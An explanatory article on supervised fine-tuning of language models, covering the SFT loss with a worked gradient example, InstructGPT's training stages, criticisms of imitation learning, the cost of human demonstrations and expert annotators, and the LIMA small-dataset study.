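# Learning from demonstrations: supervised fine-tuning of language models on example responses, and its limits

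## How a language model is trained on example responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a language model behaves by training it on example responses. People or other models write the kind of responses the developer wants, and the training raises the probability that the model assigns to them. SFT is usually the first step in turning a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a widely used first stage of alignment pipelines, the sequences of training steps that bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want. OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, made the method well known, and researchers have argued about the limits of SFT ever since.

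### What a base model does with a question

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the base model for InstructGPT.

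A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question instead of an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this problem to the training task, because GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. In OpenAI's example, a prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The completion began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continued with similar instructions about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a web page containing one such instruction may well be a list of them. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave that reason in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), describing the model as trying to "guess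 a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives more examples of this behaviour. Asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments in French. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not pick among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So the base model often has the ability to answer but does not use it reliably. OpenAI interpreted its results this way too, saying that the later training "unlocks" capabilities that were hard to reach by prompting. It said this training could teach the model only a limited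 amount that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of alignment methods, describes a score that measures how often a model answers a prompt rather than continuing it. A classifier sorts the model's outputs into "continuation-like" and "answer-like" ones, and the score is the share that are answer-like. The score rises as instruction training proceeds.

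### What a demonstration looks like

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model should imitate. The software company Databricks published a well-known collection of them in 2023 under the name Dolly; TensorFlow lists it at 15,014 records. One complete record reads:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope |
| Context | (empty) |
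| Response | Tope |
| Category | classification |

The context field holds reference text when the question needs it. In another record, the question is when Virgin Australia started operating, the context is a paragraph about the airline, and the response gives the date from that paragraph. The instruction and context together form the prompt. The category only helps people sort the collection. Databricks employees wrote the records, and Wang and colleagues report that the company told them not to copy from the web or from generative AI systems.

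Before training, software joins the prompt and the response into a single sequence of tokens, usually with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The trainer decides what goes into the response. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models solving mathematics problems in Bangla, made two demonstrations from every problem, one with only the answer as the response and one with a chain of thought (written-out reasoning) before the answer. SFT on the first kind teaches a model to answer immediately, and SFT on the second teaches it to write out its reasoning first.

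A developer who wants one narrow behaviour may need few examples. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers adapting its models, recommends starting with 50 well-crafted demonstrations and rethinking the task if those have no effect. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. A general assistant demands much more of the data because it has to respond sensibly to almost anything.

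### The loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The prefix at position $t$ is everything that comes before $y_t$, that is, the prompt and the first $t-1$ response tokens. Write $\pi$ for the model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given a prefix. The probability that the model gives to the whole response is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens one at a time:

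$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT makes this product larger. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so trainers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and change the sign, which turns the goal into making a quantity smaller. The result is the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1. The lower the probability, the more the token adds, without limit as the probability approaches zero. Trainers average or sum the loss over all the demonstrations and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. SFT uses the same loss as base-model training but applies it to chosen responses instead of a large mass of found text.

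One difference is that the sum usually runs over response tokens only, although the model still receives the prompt as input. The training code multiplies each token's term by a mask, which is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. *Aegis* (2025), which uses SFT to train models that find errors in multi-agent systems, gives the usual reason, which is that the model should learn to produce responses without being penalized for failing to predict the input. The choice of mask can affect results, so *MathShikkha* uses the same mask for demonstrations with and without reasoning. Otherwise, an effect of the mask could be mistaken for an effect of the reasoning.

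During training, the prefix always comes from the demonstration, a practice called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have opened the response with a different word, at the second position it still receives the demonstrator's first word, and the loss depends on the probability it then assigns to the demonstrator's second word. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on which tokens are worth training on, includes this in its notation by conditioning every prediction on "the preceding ground-truth tokens." Teacher forcing makes training efficient because all the prefixes are known in advance, so the model can process every position of a response in a single pass. The model generates no text during SFT, but when people use it, every prefix after the prompt consists of its own tokens.

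### One training step

In another Dolly record, the question is why camels can survive for long without water, and the response begins "Camels use the". Suppose each of these three words is one token and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Token in the demonstration | Prefix after the prompt | Probability $p$ | Loss, $-\log p$ | Push on its logit, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
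| Camels | (nothing yet) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| use | Camels | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| the | Camels use | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

The loss over the three tokens is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22 = 3.22 (the terms are rounded). As a check, the probability of the three-token sequence is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, and −log 0.04 is also 3.22. More than two thirds of the loss comes from the second token, to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.1.

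The last column shows what training does about it. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary the model first computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

If $y$ is the demonstration's token, the loss at this position is $-\log \pi_y$, which equals $-z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Differentiating with respect to any logit gives

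$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) and *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), which both propose changes to SFT, start from this same expression. Training moves against the gradient, so each logit moves in proportion to its target (1 or 0) minus its predicted probability. The logit of "use" gets an upward push of 0.9, four and a half times the push on "the".

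Every other token gets a downward push equal to its own probability. For example, suppose the model considers only three words after "Camels", with "store" at 0.6, "have" at 0.3 and "use" at 0.1, and the next word in the example response is "use". The pushes are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, which sum to zero. If the logits moved by these amounts, the new probabilities would be about 0.41 for "store", 0.28 for "have" and 0.31 for "use", and the loss at this position would fall from 2.30 to 1.18. "Store" loses the most because it had the highest probability, even though "Camels store fat in their humps" would have been a good answer. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) attributes this drop in probability to the softmax alone, because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token lowers its competitors, and the loss has no separate term that penalises any of them.

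Training changes the logits indirectly, through the model's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation converts the pushes on the logits at all positions in a batch of demonstrations into a gradient on the weights, and an optimiser then changes the weights by a small amount. Tokens with lower predicted probability generally still have larger effects. *ProFit* proves that the gradient on the weights is at least a constant times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability, so an unexpected token cannot have a negligible effect. According to *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, the positions where the model is most uncertain tend to dominate the updates when there are few demonstrations.

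This emphasis on surprising tokens comes from using the logarithm in the loss, and other functions are possible. For a general loss $f(p)$, *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* writes the push on the demonstration's token as the error, $1-p$, multiplied by a "gate" equal to $-f'(p)\,p$. With $f(p) = -\log p$, the gate is 1 at every probability, so the push equals the error. With $f(p) = -p$, the gate would be $p$ itself. "Use" would then get a push of only 0.09, less than the 0.16 for "the", and training would mostly reinforce tokens that were already plausible under the model. Standard SFT instead pushes hardest where the model gives the demonstrator's token a low probability, and whether that is desirable depends on whether the model or the demonstrator is right.

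### Imitation learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to text. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a skill from records of an expert performing it. Each recorded situation is an input, the expert's action is the correct label, and the system is trained on these pairs with ordinary supervised learning. The classic early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau developed in the late 1980s to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driving work also showed that small errors can lead the system into situations missing from the expert's records, and the same concern applies to text.

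*Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which cites Pomerleau for the method, treats the incomplete token sequence as the situation and the next token as the action. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses the field's standard terms: the prefix is a state, the token is an action, the full response is a trajectory, and the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions in states. They caution that language modelling does not simply reduce to classical reinforcement learning. Generating text is simpler than driving in one respect. A van's next situation depends on the road and the traffic, but a language model's next state is just the old prefix plus one token, so the consequences of an action within a response are known in advance.

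### InstructGPT and the steps after SFT

InstructGPT is the historical template for where SFT sits among other kinds of training. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and applied three steps.

The team first used SFT to train the model for 16 passes over demonstrations that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but further passes improved both human ratings of the model's responses and scores from the reward model described below. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by reward score rather than SFT loss. This was an early sign that predicting a particular demonstrator's words and giving responses that people like are related but separate skills.

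For the next step, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Judgments of this kind, about which of two or more responses to a prompt is better, are preference data. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r$. For a pair in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$, the loss is

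$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, it is 0.13. Training on such pairs raises the score of the better response relative to the worse one, so the rejected response affects the outcome directly.

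The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), training in which the model writes responses, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Here the model answered customers' prompts, about 31,000 of them with no human labels attached, and the reward model did the scoring. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the weights to increase

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

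averaged over the model's own responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. On average it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without such a penalty the model can drift towards text that scores well with an imperfect reward model and that people would not in fact like. The final InstructGPT models also trained on some of GPT-3's original data during this step, which reduced the damage that RL did to their performance on public benchmarks.

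The SFT model was the starting point for RL, the reference in the penalty, the network from which the team built its reward model, and the source of most of the responses that contractors ranked. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes SFT's main role in such pipelines as providing a robust initial policy. It cites evidence that starting from demonstrations works significantly better than starting from the base model, although one 2022 project managed with a prompted model instead of SFT.

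To compare the stages, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors judge responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a prefix of well-chosen examples (two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix). The SFT model ranked above both, and the RL models did best. At the full size of 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), to prompted GPT-3 in 71% (±4 points), and to the SFT model in about 73%. The 71% and 73% figures are too close to establish how much SFT adds to a good prompt. SFT's ranking above prompted GPT-3 comes from comparing each model's responses with those of the SFT model.

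Most of the contractors in these tests had also written or ranked the training data, which could have favoured the trained models, but a separate group with no part in the training gave similar results. A more important problem for comparing SFT with RL is that the RL model benefited from rankings for some 33,000 prompts as well as all the demonstrations. It also took about twelve times as much computation to train as the SFT model, though both took very little compared with GPT-3 itself. The experiment shows that rankings and RL added a good deal to SFT, but not how much OpenAI would have gained by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

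The stages also differ in who writes the training text. Responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained are on-policy data. Responses from any other source, such as a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model, are off-policy data. Zhao and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction because it determines which states a model is trained in. Off-policy data can show a model behaviour that it would rarely produce unaided, while on-policy data lets training correct the model in the states it reaches. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, and the RL step of InstructGPT is on-policy. The ranked responses are harder to classify, since most came from SFT models and became off-policy for the RL model as soon as it began to change.

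The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the source of the responses, not the loss, so a trainer can also apply the SFT loss to text that the model itself has just written. The terms are not quite the same as "online" and "offline", which in the RL literature usually describe whether new data keeps arriving during training or the dataset is fixed from the start.

Training pipelines have become more complex since 2022. Zhao and colleagues review recent systems that add further stages of preference training, RL on tasks where a program can check the answer, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another. Most of these systems still include SFT, often at more than one stage.

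### The charges against SFT

Surveys written soon after InstructGPT already listed the objections that later papers repeat when they propose an alternative to SFT.

One objection is cost. Wang and colleagues call collecting high-quality data "costly and time-consuming" for both SFT and preference training. In *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) write that high labour costs always limit the number of demonstrations, and that for some tasks people struggle to write an expert response at all. They add that comparing responses a model has already written is easier than writing one.

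The surveys also criticise SFT for making no use of bad answers. Wang and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation, because a model learns only about the best responses and gets no detailed comparison with weaker ones. Yao and colleagues credit SFT with stable training and quick convergence, but list "a lack of negative feedback" as one of its two drawbacks. *RLHF Deciphered* also argues that SFT does not penalise hallucination, the confident statement of things that are false.

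The other drawback that Yao and colleagues name is "poor generalization to unseen user inputs." The complaint is that the examples don't match the model's later use, and it has since taken several forms. The original version concerns prompts unlike those in the training set. A related version is that the example responses may be unlike anything the model would write itself. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) makes this point in RL terms, calling SFT an off-policy approach "akin to behavior cloning" that typically needs large volumes of high-quality data to perform robustly. A third version is that teacher forcing trains the model on prefixes the demonstrator wrote, but in use the model has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself.

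## What demonstrations cost, and why variety costs more

A developer who wants demonstrations has to find people who can write good answers, test them, and give them guidelines so that different writers answer in a consistent way. Each example then needs a prompt, an answer and a check by someone else. If the set covers several fields, with $N_d$ examples in field $d$, the total cost is roughly

$$C = \sum_d \big[ F_d + N_d\,(p_d + a_d + q_d) \big]$$

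Here $F_d$ is the cost of recruiting, screening and guidelines for a field, and $p_d$, $a_d$ and $q_d$ are the costs per example of the prompt, the answer and the quality check.

More examples in a field the developer already covers add only the cost per example, but a new field also adds a set-up cost. Suppose that setting up a field costs $5,000 and each example costs $50. Then 1,000 examples cost $55,000 in one field and $100,000 if spread over ten. Prompts may also get more expensive as the set grows, because writers think of the obvious requests first.

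### How OpenAI collected the InstructGPT data

The InstructGPT paper describes each of these steps, so it is still a useful example even though its models are old. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, they had them flag sensitive text, rank model responses, and answer prompts that needed careful handling. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own judgments and scored the answers from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement and an average score of 6. The team also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about.

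After hiring the contractors, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each kind of task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. They also had to decide which goals came first when goals conflicted. For the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to do the reverse. Guidelines can therefore be a recurring expense, because changing the rules may leave earlier answers out of date.

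Contractors also had to write the first prompts, because customers of plain GPT-3 rarely submitted instructions. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several example questions and answers, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying to join OpenAI's waiting list. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released a test version in early 2021, and its users then supplied real requests. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, accepted at most 200 from each user, and filtered out personal information.

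| Use in training | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Only 11% of the demonstration prompts came from customers. The total of 12,725 also overstates the variety, because the researchers built many examples from the same instruction. A contractor might write an instruction to label a tweet's sentiment, along with several labeled tweets. The researchers could then make one training example from each tweet by asking about that tweet and putting the others in the prompt as worked examples.

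Most of the answers were short. Answers to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. Including those held back for validation, the answers totaled about 620,000 tokens, about as much text as four or five novels.

### Writing an answer and ranking answers

Someone who writes an ideal explanation of a contract clause has to work out what the clause does, decide what the reader needs to know, draft the explanation and check it. When ranking four existing explanations, the same person can often reject one because of a single visible mistake. Ranking should therefore take less time than writing when the answers are long and the mistakes are easy to see.

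The writer also has to be able to do the task. SFT raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, so if the writer misreads a contract clause, the model learns to repeat the misreading. Someone who knows less can still provide useful information by ranking responses, if they choose the better one more often than not. This advantage of ranking shrinks when mistakes are hard to spot. Choosing between two plausible legal memos may take as much research as writing one.

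Ranking also produces several comparisons per prompt. Each InstructGPT ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts yielded at least 199,000 comparisons. But these comparisons overlap, because if response A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine responses have $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no judgments could carry. The overlap also made the reward model overfit in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this.

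Some of the judgments were also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). If every pair had one right answer and contractors made mistakes independently, each would be right about 84% of the time, since 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three contractors would be right about 93% of the time but cost three times as much. The separate group of contractors, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. Screening does not seem to have raised agreement, though much of the test concerned sensitive content.

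Ranking may not have saved OpenAI time on each prompt. Many demonstrations were only a sentence or so long, whereas a ranker scored every response from 1 to 7, answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the whole set. Published prices for simple tasks also differ little. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites one estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and another of $0.67 for a preference judgment. The argument that demonstrations cost much more is more convincing for long answers in specialist fields, where writing can take hours.

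### What variety is worth

OpenAI could have avoided much of this expense by using existing data. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of public language-processing datasets with written instructions added to each task. To test this data, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, nearly 80 times the number of demonstrations. They then used the reward model to choose the best version of each model.

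Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, but worse than the SFT model trained on contractors' demonstrations. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's responses to the SFT model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8% (both ±2 points), though the paper calls the difference slight. Measured by contractors' preferences, the gap was about as large as the one between the SFT model and the final InstructGPT model.

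The researchers' main explanation is that the public datasets cover the wrong mix of tasks. Dataset builders favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Contractors who labelled customers' requests put only about 18% of them in those two categories, and about 57% in open-ended writing and brainstorming. A customer might want a short story about a bear at the beach or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Even many examples of choosing the right label give a model little practice at either. The researchers add that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those real users care about.

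The comparison is weaker evidence for variety itself. The 57% and 18% figures describe the ranking prompts, which came mostly from customers, while contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts. The SFT model had another advantage, because most of the people who judged the responses belonged to the team that had written its training answers. An experiment on variety alone would change the number of task types and keep the writers and guidelines the same. The result does show that a very large number of examples did not compensate for a poor match with what users wanted.

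Real requests are one way to get a better match, but using them raises privacy concerns. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took real requests only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told users that their data could be used for training. More recently, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations can include sensitive personal information.

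### How large the bill is

Developers rarely publish what they spend on human data, so outside estimates rely on indirect evidence. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* adds up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. It compares the total with the reported computing costs of training six models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

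The two totals do not cover the same activity. The labelling companies' revenue includes their profit margins and work for customers who trained none of the six models, but leaves out annotation by developers' own staff. The computing figure covers only the final training runs and excludes earlier research and the construction of data centres, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. Labelling companies also sell rankings, test questions and problems for RL as well as demonstrations. The estimate supports the view that human data had become a major expense by 2024, but it does not show how much any developer spent on demonstrations.

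Their estimate of growth needs even more caution. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute the labelling figure largely to Mercor's growth. Mercor's annualised revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million, but Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor could not account for most of an 88-fold rise in the industry's total. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates, which a small firm can dominate if it grows very fast.

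Zhu and Kang also estimate the costs of two models. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into SQL database queries, needed about $360 of computing and about $60,000 for 600 annotations, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, they compare about $500,000 of computing with $14 million for 140,000 training examples. Both data costs assume a price of $100 per example, and they say the MiniMax figure is what the data would have cost if people had labelled it instead of another model. Both projects used RL, so the examples were problems to practise on rather than demonstrations to copy.

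They point out that data would still cost more than computing if the price they assumed per example were ten times too high. The two costs would be equal at $0.60 per example for SkyRL-SQL and about $3.60 for MiniMax-M1. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a price of $0.50 to $1.00 for a simple written example. At that price, the 600 annotations would cost between $300 and $600, close to the computing cost. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the work needs an expert, whose time can easily cost $100 an hour.

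### What experts are paid

By late 2026, advertisements commonly offered rates of that size. In November, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported that platforms were recruiting specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. In October, Bloomberg found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

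Rates vary widely even within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board updates daily, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, platforms' advertised rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Some of the gap may come from differences in the work, since these fields include many different jobs.

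Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what people take home. Lora Kelley reported in the New York Times that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (the story also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or 80 minutes' pay at $100 an hour, so many contractors must work short hours, earn much less than the advertised rates, or both. At that pace, the payments come to nearly $1.5 billion a year, before Mercor's own charges.

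High hourly rates add up when each demonstration takes hours to write. Josh Dzieza described one Mercor project in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 republished as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Hundreds of people wrote prompts and ideal answers, spending several hours on each task, and other workers reviewed the results. At three hours per answer and $100 an hour, a set the size of InstructGPT's would cost about $3.8 million before review.

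Recruitment and supervision also cost money. The writer at the centre of Dzieza's story, who used the name Katya, had to interview with an AI system, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the workers it had been cancelled. Short projects like this let a developer buy new kinds of data quickly, but the platform has to keep finding and vetting people, and the workers risk suddenly losing their income.

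### From ideal answers to checklists

The workers on Katya's project also wrote a detailed list of criteria for each ideal answer. The industry calls such a checklist a rubric. For a request to review a lease, one criterion might be that the answer identifies the tenant's right to leave early, and another that it gives the correct notice period. A grader, who may be a person or another model, marks each criterion as met or not met. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and its mark $c_i$ is 1 or 0, a simple score for the answer is

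$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A demonstration gives the model one answer to copy, while a checklist can be used to score any number of answers to the same prompt, including good ones that the expert did not think of. In RL, that may mean hundreds of the model's own attempts. The expert writes the checklist only once, although each attempt still needs grading. But the expert has to foresee what matters in an answer, and a poor answer can score highly by meeting every criterion on a careless checklist.

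Dzieza attributes the demand for checklists to the success of training on software. A computer can run a program and test whether it works, so models could improve at coding by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars to have professionals write down what good work in their field consists of.

His story is good evidence that checklists have become a substantial part of expert work, but it does not show how developers divide their budgets or whether spending on ideal answers has fallen. The workers on Katya's project wrote both checklists and ideal answers, and writing the ideal answer first probably made it easier to say what was good about it.

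### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

A developer with a fixed annotation budget has to decide how much of it to spend on demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the researchers spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget on demonstrations and the rest on preference data.

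Each run began with SFT on the demonstrations, if there were any. The researchers then trained on the preference data, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They first assumed that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, then tested other prices.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best results usually came from devoting a larger share to preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. OpenAI happened to use close to a quarter for InstructGPT, where demonstrations made up 28% of the annotated prompts, although each ranking provided many preference pairs.

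Removing demonstrations entirely worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt told it to work step by step. DPO penalises moving away from the starting model, so it made step-by-step answers only somewhat more common and did not teach the required format. The researchers confirmed this by reading 50 responses. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first largely solved the problem and raised performance on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. Weakening DPO's penalty also helped slightly, which supports the explanation. But even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone on mathematics.

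The advice to buy mostly preference data held under most of the prices the researchers tried, which ranged from demonstrations costing ten times as much as preferences to a fifth as much. Larger shares of demonstrations made sense only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper. When GPT-4o produced the annotations, a demonstration cost $0.0023, about twice the $0.0011 for a preference judgment.

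These results may not carry over to the large developers. The study did not test models above 10 billion parameters or on-policy methods such as InstructGPT's RL. It also trained and tested each skill separately and assumed that prompts were already available, which leaves out much of the cost of variety. The assumption about prompts also affects the comparison itself, because the researchers got worse results in early experiments when they used the same prompts for both kinds of data, so they used separate sets. A developer who follows their method may therefore need to pay for new prompts at each stage.

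## Cheaper sources of demonstrations

A developer can avoid paying people to write every answer by using fewer examples, having a model generate both prompts and answers, or training on a stronger model's answers or the best of its own model's answers.

### A thousand good examples

The best-known case for small datasets is *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model, on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training or RL. They wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough.

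The researchers took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They chose highly rated Stack Exchange answers and used software to discard any that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and adapted 50 examples from an existing dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

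The number of examples understates the amount of text. Going by the average lengths in the paper, the answers came to about 685,000 tokens before trimming, slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations (the two models divide text into tokens differently). More than half of the answer text came from wikiHow articles, and the researchers wrote only about a tenth from scratch. Much of the saving therefore came from reusing text that volunteers had already written and moderated, which is possible only where the web has good answers in roughly the right form. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that constructing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

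Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The crowd workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples from the Alpaca dataset. This comparison is the most useful because both models had the same base.

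In further tests, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point, but increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, although the two sites also differ in other ways.

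A small set also leaves gaps, though these may take few examples to fill once someone notices them. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. The training data also included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful or toxic requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of the 10 malicious test prompts.

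*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested whether general examples also help with harder tasks. It compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples produced far better results. Yet when GPT-4o judged the responses to the mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses, many of which were wrong. LIMA's own evaluation relied on preferences, so it may have missed such errors. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that much of the difference between base models and assistants is stylistic, but that reasoning may be less superficial.

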